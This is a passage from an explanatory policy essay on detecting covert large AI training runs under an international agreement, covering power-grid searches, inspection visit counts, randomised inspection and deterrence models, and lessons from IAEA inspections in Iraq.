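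Parshall also looked for the rhythm of training in grid measurements by adding recordings of real jobs to real background data. The rhythm was detected anywhere from every hour to almost never, depending on where the meter was and how the cluster was connected. False alarms are a more basic obstacle. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and one false alarm a day on each would produce 6 million a month. Average load and load factor are cruder measures but more practical for searching a whole country.

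### How many visits a search would take

A cluster is harder to find when it shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the utility would notice the cluster only if it made up more than a fifth of the customer's electricity use. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 H100s, and only a visit would show which of them, if any, were doing so.

This is a search of a fixed list. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years needs about 131 such clusters. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the inspection formula given earlier requires

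235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300 visits

or about 2,650 a year, which agrees with Parshall's figure of 2,649. The inspectors would visit only 2.3% of the candidates. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The full set of visits finds three clusters on average, so half the time the first discovery comes within about five and a half months. As with the inspections of registered chips, finishing the run in one year instead of two would not help the operator much, because the run would then need twice as many sites.

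The number of visits depends strongly on the size of the run. This table gives the visits needed each year, with the number of hidden sites in brackets:

| Size of run | 16 H100s per site | 128 H100s per site | 2,048 H100s per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

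Splitting a run into smaller pieces makes each piece harder to spot, because many more customers are large enough to mask it. About 235,000 American sites could mask 16 H100s, compared with only about 700 for 2,048. But the operator also needs more pieces, and inspectors have to find only one. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, going from 2,048 to 16 H100s per site multiplies the candidate sites by about 340 and the hidden sites by about 110, so the number of visits needed rises only from 77 to 267. If twelve of the small sites were enough for the run, inspectors would need about 26,000 visits a year.

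So splitting helps the operator, but much less than the size of the individual sites suggests. It also involves more people. Parshall expects each cluster of 16 to need a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and the host's own staff might notice an unusual installation. At the other extreme, a single site for 10²⁷ FLOP would draw about 32 megawatts. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide that, and inspectors could visit them all.

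The rules of an agreement can make it less attractive to split a training run across clusters. The draft treaty would limit the memory of an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. For 10²⁶ FLOP, an operator would then need 298 clusters (the figure mentioned earlier) instead of 131, and the number of visits needed would fall to 1,172 a year. For 10²⁷ FLOP, the operator would need almost 34,000 clusters, and ten visits a year would be enough.

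### What the visit counts leave out

These figures assume that a visit to the right site always reveals the cluster, but nobody has measured how often it would. If half of such visits failed, inspectors would need 5,297 visits a year instead of 2,649 for the 10²⁶ FLOP run on small sites. If the whole run were at one site, they would need more than four times as many visits as they would with certain detection, because they would have to go through the list repeatedly. Even this assumes that a repeat visit is as likely to succeed as the first, which is unlikely if the cluster is well hidden.

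They also assume that inspectors know how large the hidden clusters are, and so which list to use. If inspectors have to cover every size, the number for 10²⁶ FLOP rises to 6,748.

The assumption that utilities would notice any cluster above a fifth of a customer's load is also optimistic. Parshall tested a very simple rule that flagged any customer whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. On real meter data with artificial clusters added, the rule missed 17% to 26% of the clusters it should have caught. Putting the missed customers back on the candidate list roughly doubles the number of visits. A better rule would presumably miss fewer.

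If these three corrections multiply, inspectors would need at least 25,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about ten times the original figure, but an agency the size of OSHA could still manage it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take around 180,000 visits, so inspectors would have to visit most of the list every year. The method therefore remains practical for large runs even under quite pessimistic assumptions, but not for small ones.

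Parshall's exclusion of sites that generate their own electricity is harder to correct for. These sites would not appear in the grid data, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that data centres with their own power plants may become normal. Large generators leave other traces, such as fuel deliveries and emissions, but a verifier would have to look for them separately.

The other assumption is that whoever supplies the data is honest. Parshall's calculation is for a government searching its own territory for someone else's cluster. It could give the United States reasonable confidence that no American company was secretly training a forbidden model. China would have less reason to trust the same search, because American authorities would supply both the meter readings and the list of candidate sites. If the government itself ran the covert project, it could leave the project's sites out of the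 data, and no number of visits would find them.

### Do the methods fail independently?

Combining several search methods greatly reduces the chance of missing a covert site if the methods fail for unrelated reasons. For example, if tracing chips, examining satellite images and searching the grid each miss 30% of covert projects, and the misses are independent, all three together miss only 2.7%.

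*How to Catch a GPU* describes satellite images and power data as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. That is a good reason to combine them, but it shows only that one can succeed where the other fails. Both work less well on smaller sites, and both fail if a site is underground and has its own power supply. If satellites miss a site, we should therefore be less confident that grid data would reveal it.

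The operator's identity is an even more important common cause of failure. A state that can divert chips before an agreement begins can probably also disguise a building and alter its utilities' records. Suppose that a fifth of covert projects belong to states that can defeat all three methods, and that each method misses an eighth of the rest. Each method still misses 30% of projects, as before, but all three now fail together about 20% of the time, more than seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real ones.

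Independence is a more reasonable assumption for a private company in a country that cooperates with the search. The company would have to buy its chips without leaving records, find a site that looked ordinary, and either persuade a large electricity customer to share its meter or generate its own power. It doesn't control the customs service or the utility, so success at one of these tasks helps little with the others.

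Against a state, the verifier has to rely on methods the state can't switch off, such as satellites and chip accounting. Satellites are useful mainly for large sites, and accounting works only if the chip factories are in countries willing to share their records. The two methods complement each other, because satellites limit how many chips a site could hold without being noticed, while accounting limits how many could be hidden in total. At present the combination is weak, since a million unexplained chips could be spread over 160 sites of 10 megawatts each.

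The limit would be much stronger if investigators could account for all but 10,000 H100-equivalents. An operator with that many would need four years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, no matter where the chips were or how well they were hidden. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two weeks on the same chips.

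## Targets that know they are being searched for

Astronomers who set limits on alien transmitters usually assume that the senders either ignore us or want us to notice them. Zhang's senders, for example, imitate fast radio bursts to be noticed. Under other hypotheses, civilisations hide, either because they fear attack (the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin) or because they have chosen to leave the Earth alone as a kind of nature reserve, an idea Hart considered. A search that finds nothing is not evidence against civilisations that hide well enough.

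Even aliens who hide presumably don't know where human telescopes are pointing, so the gaps in a survey are unrelated to where they live. But the operator of a covert training run can read the inspection rules, watch when inspectors come and go, and train its model where they are least likely to look.

### Average coverage and the worst case

Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of detecting a covert run at site A and a 10% chance at site B. An operator who picks a site by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of being detected, the average of the two. An operator who knows the numbers will use site B, where the chance is 10%. If the verifier can shift effort from A to B until both are at 50%, the average stays the same, but the informed operator is five times as likely to be detected.

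For an evasive target, the coverage in the formula for μ therefore has to be the coverage of the place the operator would choose. A search that finds nothing supports a 95% limit only if μ would have been at least 3 for every hiding place and method open to the operator, such as disguising a run on registered chips or moving it to an undeclared site.

The worst case can be too pessimistic. A private company may have no undeclared site to use, or may misjudge where the coverage is thin. Hiding can also take extra computation, and the disguise that worked best against the power meter took 93% more. But a verifier needs evidence about the particular operator before relying on any of this, and may have little about a rival state.

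### Why random visits work better than a timetable

Suppose an inspector can visit one of two data centres, A and B, each month, and a visit always reveals any covert run under way there. If the inspector goes to A in odd months and B in even months, each site is inspected half the time. An operator who knows the timetable can train at B in January, save the model, continue at A in February, and keep alternating without ever being detected.

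If the inspector tosses a coin each month instead, the operator faces a 50% chance of detection every month, wherever it trains, with no change in the number of visits. A six-month run has a 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, chance of escaping detection. The verifier can publish the odds, as long as nobody learns the result of a toss before the inspector arrives.

The verifier should go more often to a site where a visit is less likely to reveal a run. Suppose a visit to A always reveals a run, but a visit to B does so only half the time. Choosing by a fair coin gives a 50% chance of detection at A and 25% at B. Going to B two-thirds of the time makes it 33% at both, which is the best the verifier can do against an operator who picks the site where detection is less likely. Avenhaus (2004) points out in *Applications of Inspection Games* that sites where cheating would be more profitable also deserve more attention.

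A fixed number of visits creates another weakness, because the operator can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector has one visit for two months and uses it in the first, the operator can cheat safely in the second. When the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of only one-third. Even then, cheating yields a third of the full gain on average.

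A separate coin toss each month would work better. It also uses one visit on average, but a visit in the first month no longer makes the second month safe for the operator, whose expected gain falls to zero. However, the verifier must be able to pay for two visits, since both tosses may result in one.

Visits also stop being random in practice if people can see them coming. Avenhaus describes complaints in Munich in 1997 that fines collected by ticket inspectors on public transport covered only about half the inspectors' cost. One likely reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before any checks began.

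### When the risk of detection deters

Monitoring can reduce the number of covert training runs, because an operator who expects to be found out may never start one, unlike telescope searches, which have no effect on how many civilisations transmit.

Let G be what the operator gains from a run that nobody detects, P the penalty if the verifier detects it, and D the chance of detection. Measure both G and P against complying, which counts as zero. Cheating then brings an average of

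(1 − D) × G − D × P

and a rational operator cheats only if this is above zero, which means

D < G / (G + P)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties. Since D is 1 − e^(−μ), the condition also gives the number of expected detections needed for deterrence, which is ln(1 + G/P):

| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of detection needed | μ needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 0.11 |
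| Equal | 50% | 0.69 |
| 9 times | 90% | 2.3 |
| 99 times | 99% | 4.6 |

If the gain from a covert training run equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to make the attempt pointless for the operator. If the gain is nine times the penalty, one success offsets nine failures, so the chance of detection has to reach 90%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. The payoffs, chosen for illustration, are 2.5 for a country if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and the race resumes. Compared with complying, cheating gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it, which corresponds to a μ of only 0.38.

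A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring can thus be strong enough to deter cheating but far too weak to detect it reliably. If a verifier with this level of monitoring finds nothing, that excludes a covert run with only 32% confidence. Any further reassurance would depend on believing that the country made roughly this calculation and decided not to cheat. Reducing the chance of a successful violation to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring.

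False alarms weaken deterrence, because they make complying costly too. If an innocent operator has a chance α of a false alarm, and each one costs it F, Avenhaus's condition becomes

D < (G + αF) / (G + P)

In the earlier example of a power meter whose test restarted every morning, roughly 30% of innocent sites had a false alarm each year. If a false alarm harmed a site half as much as the penalty, and the gain from cheating equalled the penalty, the chance of detection over the year needed to deter cheating would rise from 50% to 57.5%.

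Successful deterrence also makes inspections look pointless. If operators comply, inspectors find nothing except false alarms and are tempted to stop. Once inspections stop, operators again have an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector announce a level of inspection and credibly commit to it. Von Stengel finds that an inspectee facing such a commitment acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

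### Decisive advantages and doubtful penalties

If an operator expects a secret model to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, G is very large, and the chance of detection needed to deter the operator approaches 100%. The operator might also expect the model to protect it from punishment, which would reduce P.

Late detection has a similar effect. The basic condition assumes that a detected operator loses everything it hoped to gain, but one that has already finished training can keep the model. If it keeps a share k of the gain, deterrence requires a D of at least

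G / ((1 − k) × G + P)

If the gain equals the penalty, deterring an operator that keeps half the gain when caught requires a 67% chance of detection, compared with 50% if it would lose the whole gain. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the formula gives more than 100%, so even certain detection would not deter the operator.

The time available to detect cheating can shrink during an agreement. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to overtake its paused rival. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years of full compliance the same work would take less than six months. Monitoring then has to produce expected detections at twice the rate to deter cheating as well as before. Between countries of equal ability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and Gan finds that no amount of monitoring deters cheating unless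 a small lead is useless.

A detected violation may also go unpunished. If the operator thinks that detection leads to punishment with probability r, and that it otherwise keeps its gain, then deterrence requires D × r to be at least G / (G + P). When the gain equals the penalty, this threshold is 50%, so an 80% chance of detection with a 50% chance of punishment is too low at 40%. Even certain detection would not deter this operator if it put the chance of punishment below 50%.

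Such doubts are reasonable if the penalty is that the other side resumes its own AI programme, because the punisher then shares the danger. Gan models a case in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leading country would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter violations. In the model, about six months of safety research lowers the risk of racing enough for the threat to work. A penalty that harmed the punisher less, such as cutting off access to new chips, might be more credible.

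Verification can also reduce the gain from defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

All of this depends on what the operator believes about D. A secret sensor may detect a violation but can't deter one. However, a verifier who discloses its sensors helps the operator work out which places aren't monitored.

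### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. It then ran a secret weapons programme that went undetected for a decade, according to *Timeline Iraq* (2004) by Jacques Baute, who headed the IAEA's office for nuclear verification in Iraq.

The inspectors had access to four locations at one research centre, Tuwaitha. A veteran of the later inspections describes the arrangement in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview from PNNL, a US national laboratory. Most of Tuwaitha's buildings were closed to inspection. Inspectors visited the others in April and November. Between visits Iraq, much like the operator who knows the timetable in the two-site example, could use those buildings for something else.

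According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA found about thirty sites with nuclear activities in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, of which Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha. Prewar inspections had therefore covered part of one site in about thirty, for a few days a year. They were a reasonable check on Iraq's declared uranium and reactor fuel. For the other sites, μ was zero, so inspection had no deterrent effect, however severe the penalty.

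Even the declared fuel was less secure than the clean results suggested. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn inspected reactor fuel into a single weapon, according to *Nuclear*, part of a 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The project ran into technical obstacles and never succeeded. Iraq's whole nuclear programme had several thousand staff when it ended in early 1991.

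Other kinds of search might have done better. The veteran in PNNL's interview recalls that Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge technology abroad left clear traces in open sources by the late 1980s. Iraq developed another method of enriching uranium almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside the project seems to have known about it. An operator who needs imported chips is more like the centrifuge buyers.

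### What the IAEA changed

The IAEA's failure in Iraq came more from a mistaken assumption than from poor measurement. Baute writes that governments had expected states to keep their promises, so the agency's job was to verify what states declared. From 1991, the agency and its members looked for ways to detect what states had not declared.

According to the Washington Institute, one part of the resulting reforms improved checks at declared sites, and the other became the Additional Protocol of 1997. Under the protocol, states give inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles of nuclear material, a technique Baute ranks among their most effective. They now routinely study satellite images before a visit.

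These changes let the IAEA make a much stronger statement about a country than it could in the 1980s. Its "broader conclusion" is that it has found no sign that a state has diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or kept any undeclared material or activities. It had drawn this conclusion for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. But the Protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. It also doesn't let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the veteran in PNNL's interview worries about the common belief that it does.

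### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The 1991 ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time. They left in December 1998 and came back in November 2002 to find out whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

IAEA inspectors in Iraq had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, including 27 new ones, by 17 March 2003, and had entered more than 1,600 buildings, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). They gave no warning of the vast majority of these inspections, and Iraq let them into every place they asked to see. They also drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors and sampled the main rivers.

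Inspectors chose places with known technical abilities, new buildings spotted in satellite images, and sites that other governments suggested. The rule of three doesn't apply because this wasn't a random sample of Iraqi buildings. Iraq could have kept a weapons programme away from all these sites, but the programme would still have needed uranium, precision machinery and specialists, which the inspectors checked separately. Iraq's known uranium was still under IAEA seal. The inspectors located every critical machine tool they had previously tagged, and learned that fewer than a third of the former centrifuge staff still worked at the successor company. A hidden programme would have had to get around all of these checks.

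On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. In the same statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he acknowledged that any verification process has uncertainties and promised further investigation. The inspectors never finished their review, because they had to leave before the US-led invasion later that month.

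US Vice President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei "frankly, is wrong", and pointed to the IAEA's record on Iraq, according to a transcript in Media Matters' *NBC's O'Donnell allowed Cheney to mislead on CIA Iraq intelligence "breakdown"* (2006). The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it.

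It was reasonable to ask about the IAEA's record, but its earlier failure was a poor guide to what unannounced inspectors with access to the whole country would miss, because the earlier inspectors had access to only four locations, twice a year. A strong prior belief may have mattered more. Someone who was 90% sure that a programme existed would still be 64% sure after an unsuccessful search that had an 80% chance of finding it.

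Such a person should also have considered whether the evidence for that belief still held up. The IAEA concluded that documents about a uranium sale from Niger were forged, and that aluminium tubes some feared were meant for centrifuges were probably for rockets. Anyone who responds to each failed search by assuming the target is even better hidden will learn nothing from null results.

The inspectors would have been right even if they had not searched, because there was no programme to find, so their being right does not prove that they would have found one. Better evidence comes from 1991, when inspectors with the same rights seized enrichment equipment and forced Iraq to admit to a programme it was trying to hide. The 2002 river survey provided a little more evidence when it detected radioactive material from Iraq's permitted medical use.

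The Iraq Survey Group found two small cases that the inspections had missed, in which scientists had kept enrichment documents or equipment. The inspections therefore put an upper limit on the possible size of any programme but did not show that nothing remained.

Inspections may also have helped keep the programme from restarting. Baute believes they deterred prohibited work on any significant scale, though he concedes that deterrence is hard to measure. Senior Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group they had assumed Saddam would resume the programme once UN sanctions ended, which suggests that he had weighed the penalty. But bombing had destroyed much of the equipment and sanctions made replacing it difficult, so we can't tell how much of his restraint was due to the inspectors.
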